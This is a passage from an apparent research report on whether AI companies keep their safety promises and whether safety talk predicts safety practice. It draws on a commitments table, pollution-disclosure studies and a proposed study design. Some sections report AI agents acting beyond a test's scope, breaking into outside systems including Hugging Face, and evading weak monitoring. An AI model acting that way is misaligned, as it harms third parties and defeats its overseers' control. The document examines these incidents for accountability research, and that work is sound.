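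Almost all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, including the story it gave Axios. The posts are still useful because they are detailed and contain admissions. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all training runs in which models used tools. But only an outsider with access to the company's records could confirm how long the run stopped.

### Results

| Promise | What an outsider could check | What happened | Result |
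|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | A banned category, limited by "principal purpose" | Google removed it in February 2025 | Revised |
| OpenAI, 2018: help a careful rival | Very little, since OpenAI judges the odds | Left out of new principles in April 2026 | Not tested |
| OpenAI, 2023: 20% of computing power | A share and a period, but not the amounts | Team dissolved after ten months, reportedly without its share | Broken for the team; cannot tell for the total |
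| Anthropic, 2023: stricter safeguards for dangerous models | Which safeguards it announced, and when | Applied in May 2025, eight days after a narrowing | Kept, after a revision |
| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall short | Whether the company announces a pause | Dropped in February 2026 | Revised |
| Seoul signatories, 2024: publish a framework | Whether the document existed on 10 February 2025 | Most published; six had not by late 2025 | Kept by most, broken by some |
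| OpenAI, 2025: halt development of a Critical model | A threshold, but not what "halt" covers | Work slowed in August 2026, then resumed | Kept on a narrow reading |
| OpenAI, 2025: lower requirements only on strict conditions | Whether it announces a change | No announced use | Not tested |

### Do specific promises last longer?

Specific promises were easier to judge, but not clearly more likely to be kept. Most companies met the deadline in the Seoul pledge, but the 20% figure in OpenAI's pledge seems to have protected the team very little. The resources each promise required may explain the difference better. Publishing a framework takes a few employees some months, while a fifth of a company's computing power could otherwise be used to train products. Eight cases are too few to separate the effect of precision from that of the resources required.

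The smaller promises in Anthropic's policy show a similar problem. In 2023 it promised to test its models at least every three months. It later disclosed that it had once been three days late, and it extended the interval to six months. On a strict count, that is one promise broken and then weakened. A company that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would have no recorded breach. Counting breaches therefore penalizes companies that make precise promises, and a fair comparison should also count promises that are too vague to break.

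Anthropic dropped the pause commitment and partly replaced it with dated public goals, which it said were not hard commitments. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for getting around its filters against biological and chemical weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. That is a good result, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded itself.

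Anthropic also promised to report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. It published the first report with the new policy on 24 February, and its *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August. If no report came out in between, the August report was on time only if it appeared by 24 August. The cover gives only the month, so a researcher would need an archived copy to check.

### Revising and breaking a promise

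A company that announces a change to a promise before the promise comes due has not deceived anyone about what it will do next. Employees, customers and regulators have time to react, and the company may be right that the old rule was bad. Anthropic also warned early on that its policy would change, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. Judging its conduct by a version not in force at the time would be unfair.

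A promise gives no protection if the company can revise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's promise to pause was meant to hold it back when competition made pausing expensive, yet Anthropic gave competition as one of its reasons for dropping the promise. Google also cited competition when it dropped its promise on weapons, which was supposed to withstand the same pressure. The strongest reply is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Anyone who accepts this should conclude that the original promise was a mistake, and should expect companies to drop other promises to act alone.

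According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts".

The timing of a revision helps to tell an ordinary update from an attempt to avoid a commitment. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the company had to meet it. In another case, Anthropic wrote on 10 February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic's policy required the company to develop a case explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the requirement.

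This does not prove that Anthropic changed the rules to avoid them. Companies learn most about a rule's flaws when they are about to apply it, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model that same day, as it had promised in 2025. Still, a researcher should record the number of days between each revision and the date the old wording would have applied, and whether the revision weakened or strengthened the promise. Weakening a promise two years before it comes due is much less suspicious than weakening it in the same month. If the company announces the change only after the old wording has come due, the promise counts as "broken", whatever the new version contains.

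### How the choice of cases affects the answer

These eight promises are a poor sample. Most are well known because somebody accused a company of abandoning them, and promises that companies keep rarely make the news.

Suppose a framework contains 60 promises, of which the company keeps 50 and weakens 10. Journalists write about eight of the weakened promises and two of the kept ones. A researcher who starts from press coverage will find that the company weakened 80% of its promises, when the true figure is 17%. This section deliberately adds demanding promises that companies kept, which makes its set more varied but no more representative.

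OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the eight rows, largely because they have published so many commitments. DeepSeek has no rows because it has promised very little, so a table like this could make it look more dependable than OpenAI or Anthropic.

The findings also depend on when a study ends. A study of Anthropic ending in October 2026 would have recorded a dropped commitment and no pause. A study of OpenAI ending in mid-August would have found its large run on hold and no sign of Astra's release.

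A better design starts with every framework in force on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2025. The researcher lists all the promises in them and draws a random sample from each company. Someone who does not know what happened next writes the criteria for judging each promise, and the researcher then follows all the sampled promises to the same end date. Zhu's study of 710 commitments comes close to this for revisions, because it compares whole documents and not just famous passages. But comparing versions can only show what happened to the wording, so someone still has to find out what the company did about each promise in the sample.

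## Testing whether attention to safety predicts practice

Checking individual promises shows whether a company did what it wrote, but not whether companies that write more about safety are more careful in general. Readers often assume they are when they take a long safety page as a good sign. Whether that assumption is right depends on why companies write about safety.

### Why companies talk about safety

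A company may write about danger because it believes the danger is real and wants to reduce it. Economists make a related argument about disclosure in general. They argue that a company with a good record has a reason to publish the details, since investors and customers would otherwise assume it was average, and that false claims can be costly enough to keep a company with a bad record quiet. If this is right, companies that are more careful about safety should write more about it.

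Companies may also write about safety in response to pressure. Legitimacy theory holds that companies depend on public acceptance and use their reports to defend it. If so, companies write more about safety when they are criticised, and those with poor records may write the most.

Finally, talking about safety may help a company sell something or shape the law. In September 2026, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in the article ABC News carried, that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Both companies were preparing to sell shares. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

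The three explanations differ most clearly on timing.

| Explanation | Who talks most | When talk should rise | What conduct should look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Careful companies | When a company learns of a danger, even if nobody is watching | Better at the same time or soon afterwards |
| Pressure | Criticised companies | After an incident, a lawsuit or bad press, including at a rival | Poor beforehand, and not necessarily better later |
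| Sales or regulation | Companies with shares to sell or a law to influence | Before a share sale, a product launch or a vote | No lasting change |

The warnings of September 2026 fit every row of the table. AI had been improving unusually fast since the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic was two months from its share listing. Counting that month's statements can't show which of these prompted the warnings.

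Statements are better evidence of belief when the speaker has fewer other motives for making them. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its founding, Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He had no AI product to sell, so belief is the simplest explanation. In November 2023, with ChatGPT on sale, he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. If warnings of extinction mainly helped to sell AI, he had more reason to make them then than in 2015.

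Other technology leaders with AI to sell did not adopt the theme either. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. But the warnings may have been more useful to a young laboratory that needed worried donors and recruits than to a company that already had customers, so these examples count against only the simplest version of the sales explanation.

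### What researchers found about pollution

Accounting researchers have studied a similar question about polluting companies since 1980. They score what each company publishes about the environment, then compare the score with a measure of how much the company pollutes. *Is environmental disclosure good for the environment?* (Cho, Maurice and colleagues, 2016) found 27 such studies, with contradictory results.

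The earliest studies found no link. Ingram and Frazier (1980) scored the annual reports of 40 American companies and compared them with ratings by a nonprofit, the Council on Economic Priorities. Three more studies of 26 to 50 companies, published by 1990, also found no link.

Later studies found that cleaner companies disclosed more. Al-Tuwaijri and colleagues (2004) measured the share of toxic waste that 198 large American companies recycled, and scored the presence and quality of the companies' pollution disclosures. Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries. They scored only voluntary disclosures, using a new index based on international guidelines for sustainability reports. Better performers again disclosed more, although some patterns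 in the data fitted only the pressure explanation.

Other researchers found the reverse. Patten (2002) compared the 1990 annual reports of 131 American companies with their toxic releases in 1988. After he allowed for size and industry, companies with worse records disclosed more. The effect was stronger outside the industries known for pollution, perhaps because a bad record brought those companies attention they were not used to. A 2012 study of 92 manufacturers that measured performance by a *Newsweek* ranking also found that poor performers disclosed more.

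Clarkson and colleagues thought that earlier indexes had measured companies' commitment to the environment poorly. The choice of index might matter because any polluter can write that it cares about nature, but it can't easily publish figures that show falling emissions. A score will therefore favor clean companies if it rewards checkable facts, and polluters that write a lot if it rewards general statements.

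But results still conflicted when researchers used better measures of disclosure. Ling (2007) applied the same framework to 74 American companies and found that the worse performers disclosed more. A 2011 study of 51 Australian companies, which Clarkson also worked on, found the same. *The relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, a critical review, examines another possible reason for the conflict, the inconsistent ways researchers measured pollution.

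Cho and colleagues combined the 16 studies that reported enough data, which covered 2,672 companies. The average correlation between disclosure and performance was 0.013, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.80). This implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.09 to 0.11, so even a modest average link is unlikely. Cho and colleagues found that the decade of the data helped explain why the studies disagreed, but the measure of disclosure, the measure of pollution, country and industry did not.

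That check used only sixteen studies, which are few for comparing subgroups, and one researcher coded them all. About 82% of the variation in the studies' results was more than chance would produce, so the average of zero probably combines settings where disclosure accompanied good performance with settings where it accompanied bad performance. Cho and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that sampling error caused all the variation, but this contradicts their own test, in which the results varied more than five times as much as sampling error would explain.

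Two studies suggest another reason for the average. Dawkins and Fraas (2011) found that both the best and the worst of 363 American companies disclosed more about climate change than those in the middle. A study of 533 Chinese companies found a similar U-shape. An ordinary correlation can be zero when the relationship is U-shaped. A lot of disclosure would then show that a company was unusual, but not whether it was unusually good or bad.

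Researchers agree much more about what happens after disasters. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, other oil companies wrote significantly more about the environment in their next reports. Australian companies in industries affected by five major incidents did the same. In these cases, companies wrote more because they were under pressure.

### What carries over to AI

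Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts by their own agents within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026. The timing looks like a response to pressure, but a careful company would also search its records after learning of a new kind of failure at a rival. We can test which explanation fits each company by checking what it changed afterwards.

The pollution studies also support coding claims about checkable acts separately from general statements. A company can't easily falsely claim that an outside evaluator ran a three-week test, because the evaluator can deny it.

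The biggest difference is in the data on conduct. The law requires American factories to report their toxic releases to the government in pounds. AI companies have no comparable duty to report how close their models come to causing a catastrophe. Many of their statements also concern dangers that have not yet arisen, so they have no equivalent of falling emissions to publish.

Patten's pollution data came from before the reports he scored, so his study shows that bad conduct preceded talk. It can't show whether talk predicts later conduct, which is what readers of an AI company's safety page want to know. Decades of research with better data found an average link of about zero between talk and conduct, so it would be surprising if readers could learn much about an AI company from the amount of safety talk alone.

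### Evidence of conduct from outside the companies

A test needs measures of conduct that don't come from the texts being scored. Each of the available ones has a serious weakness.

| Measure | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviews | Whether a company's evidence supports its claims | The company decides what reviewers see or publish |
| Incidents | What went wrong in practice | Companies that search harder find more |
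| Release timing | Whether a company held a product back | Delays have many causes |
| Staffing | How many people work on safety, and who leaves | A company without a safety team can't lose one |
| Court findings | Whether the company's statements were misleading | Cases take years, and many end in a settlement |

The best outside reviews come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted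 that its methods would detect a higher risk.

They also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A researcher who coded only the published report would therefore have overrated the monitoring.

This measure was still not fully independent. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

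Anthropic has since allowed METR much more access. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, describes an arrangement in which six METR employees use the company's hardware, offices and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

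Reviewers who get more access can't always publish the evidence they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers can record METR's verdict but can't check most of the evidence behind it.

Repeated reviews could show whether a company is improving. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews are hard to compare because Anthropic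 had changed the threshold for automated research between the reports, and METR had extensive non-public data for the November review. Such reviews also exist only for companies that allow them, so researchers should code a company that refuses as "not reviewed" rather than count its lack of bad reviews in its favor.

#### Incidents

Outsiders sometimes discover incidents. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its released models were off. The result is good evidence about the model, but weaker evidence about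 how carefully Anthropic operates its products.

Other incidents come to light only if the company looks for them, so a company that doesn't look could report zero incidents and appear safer than one that does. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own hacking tests and, in July, reported three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the search missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Employees found those transcripts, which contained a fourth case, while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

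Anthropic's four cases could also count as one error or four, because all of them happened in tests built by the same partner, where a faulty setup connected the models to the internet. Even if they were separate events and incidents occur at random, a company that has four in a year could have a long-run average of anywhere from about one to ten a year.

#### Releases and staff

A delayed release costs money, which makes it better evidence of a company's concern for safety than a blog post. But companies delay products for many reasons. Outside pressure explains OpenAI's slowdown in August, which X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) linked to the attack on Hugging Face, at least as well as a belief in safety does. In June, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. In a study that used only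 the dates on which a model was available, that suspension would look like Anthropic's own caution.

Resignations are just as hard to interpret. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, quit in September 2026 and publicly called for a pause in development. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained that he was moving to METR because competition pushed every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He wrote that his concern was not about one company, and that luck was part of the reason Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack.

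Counting the safety researchers who leave would penalize companies that employ people who care about safety. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI had few safety researchers who could leave. The share of technical staff who work on safety is a better measure, and researchers can estimate it from public career profiles.

#### Lawsuits over safety claims

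On 14 October 2026, eight US states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable, and that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general saying that OpenAI is "hurting kids" and "lying to Iowans". OpenAI answered that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

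These are allegations, so a researcher should not score them as misconduct. But a judgment would be unusually valuable. As Neely points out, the states' case is about what OpenAI said as well as what its product does, so a court would have to compare the company's words with its conduct. The court could also compel OpenAI to produce internal documents that no researcher can obtain. The cases may never reach a judgment, however. In August, Meta ended a trial over teenagers' use of social media by agreeing to an $18 billion settlement.

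The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of chatbot safety. According to the states, ChatGPT has nearly half the American market, so OpenAI would probably face more lawsuits than its rivals even if all chatbots were equally safe.

#### The critics of Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a broad group of academics, campaigners and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and used its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public. The signatories included people who want AI development to stop and people who want it to go faster. Six days later, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatories.

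Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the gap between Anthropic's branding and its behavior. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the center's three charges:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February and dropped its commitment to pause alone.
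- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first two charges are well documented, but they rest mostly on comparisons between Anthropic's own texts. Only the lobbying charge concerns conduct that outsiders can check without relying on the company's publications, by reading lobbying records and legislators' correspondence. The statement is therefore stronger evidence that informed people distrust Anthropic's branding than it is that the company's systems are less safe than those of its rivals.

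Anthropic replied in September that it has long called for regulation. This answers the charge of opportunism but not the charge about lobbying, since a company can support regulation in general and oppose particular bills. Amodei gives a better answer to the first two charges when he argues that a company that stops alone lets others take the lead. Anthropic paused new releases twelve days after the statement, so critics could attribute the pause to pressure and supporters to belief.

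Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, so Anthropic had a strong motive to appear safe. Its critics also had a motive to speak out just before the listing, when they would get the most attention, so we can't tell from their motives who is right.

Some of the critics also rate or monitor AI companies. The statement's signatories include Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the institute's July index; and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. The index ranks Anthropic first, which is consistent with the statement because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. A researcher who treated the index, the Midas Project's complaints and the statement as three independent sources would count some of the same opinions more than once.

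### Why nine companies are too few

The institute's July grades show how easily a small sample can mislead. Its grades for information sharing are a rough measure of talk, and its grades for current harms are its closest measure of conduct. The rank correlation between the two across the nine companies is 0.82, above the roughly 0.70 needed for significance at the 5% level with a sample that size, so talk and conduct appear to go together. If the companies were ranked at random, a correlation of at least 0.70 in either direction would occur no more than 5% of the time.

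But the result depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the best grades on both measures. Among the other six companies, the correlation is 0.32, far below what would be statistically significant for a sample that small. Even for all nine, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to almost 1. The same panel graded both domains, partly from the companies' own documents, so a reviewer with a high opinion of a company may have raised both grades.

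The opposite error, missing a real correlation, is just as likely. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be useful to know, a study of nine companies would find a significant result only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 30 companies, and there are fewer than 30 frontier labs. The 2020 survey of AGI projects lists more than enough, but it predates Anthropic and xAI, and most of the startups it lists never had a model dangerous enough to test their caution.

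Using several years of data per company adds less information than it seems to, because a company that is careful in one year is usually careful in the next. Nine companies over five years give 45 rows of data. If a company's scores in any two years have a correlation of 0.8, those rows give about as much information about the differences between companies as 11 independent rows would.

Growth can also make attention to safety appear to predict practice. If a company doubles in size every year, and its safety pages and safety staff double with it, the two counts will correlate perfectly even if nobody at the company has become more careful. Almost every AI company has grown since 2020, so almost any two totals will correlate. Rates help here, as they do with word counts. One example is the number of safety researchers per 100 technical staff. Incident counts need a different divisor, such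 as the number of users or test runs, because a company with more of either has more chances for something to go wrong.

Measuring talk and conduct from the same documents also creates a false correlation between them. If a researcher counts a system card's description of outside testing as talk and the testing itself as conduct, the two scores will agree even if the company did very little testing.

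### A test that researchers could run

A better test would compare each company with its own past. It would need about 12 companies, which means including large developers such as Microsoft and Amazon that the index leaves out, and it would work as follows:

1. **Fix the plan.** Publish the list of companies, the codebook, one main measure of conduct and the analysis before scoring anything.
2. **Score the texts blind.** Remove names and dates, and give the texts to coders who do not know what happened next. If a language model helps, choose one whose training data ends before the year in which conduct is measured, since a newer model may already know the outcome.
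3. **Keep the kinds of talk apart.** Record the rate of safety words and the number of checkable commitments separately, and compare only the types of document that a company published in both years.
4. **Measure conduct a year later.** Use a second team that has not seen the scores for the texts, and only sources that the company did not write.
5. **Compare changes.** Test whether the companies whose talk increased most were also the ones whose conduct improved most in the following year.

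The share of technical staff working on safety is probably the most practical main measure, because it exists for every company and career profiles give dates for past jobs. It measures effort rather than results, so outside reviews and incidents should serve as further checks where available.

The comparison in the last step can be written as:

change in conduct = year effect + *b* × change in talk one year earlier + error

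The year effect, which is the average change across all the companies, removes anything that affected them all equally, such as a new law. The number *b* is how much more a company's conduct improved, on average, when its talk had increased by one unit more than usual.

An invented example with three companies shows why changes can give a different answer from levels.

| Company | Commitments, 2025 | Commitments, 2026 | Conduct score, 2026 | Conduct score, 2027 |
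|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

Looking only at the levels, commitments appear to predict good conduct, because in both years the company with the most commitments has the best conduct a year later, and on average both scores rise. But company A added 20 commitments and improved by 0.2, while company C added none and improved by 0.4, so *b* is negative. Company C may have had an experienced safety team all along, which wrote the commitments and also did the work.

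The same data can help separate the explanations for why companies talk about safety. If belief drives the talk, increases in checkable commitments should come before improvements in conduct. If pressure drives it, incidents and lawsuits should come before increases in talk, including at companies that had no incident of their own. If companies talk to sell shares or influence laws, their talk should rise in the months before a listing or a vote and fall back afterwards. Researchers should therefore record the dates of these events and score the texts by quarter as well as by year.

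Five years of texts from 12 companies would give at most 48 yearly changes. If those changes are roughly independent, they are enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 about four times out of five. To calculate significance, a program can shuffle the changes in talk among the companies within each year several thousand times and count how often the shuffled data produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one. The texts for 2022 to 2026 already exist, so a study could be finished in early 2028, once the conduct for 2027 is known.

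This design ignores constant differences between companies. A company that has always been careful and written about safety would add almost nothing to the result, so researchers should also publish the comparison of levels. They should decide in advance what would count as a negative answer. If the correlation across 48 changes is zero, the true correlation is unlikely to be stronger than about 0.3 in either direction.
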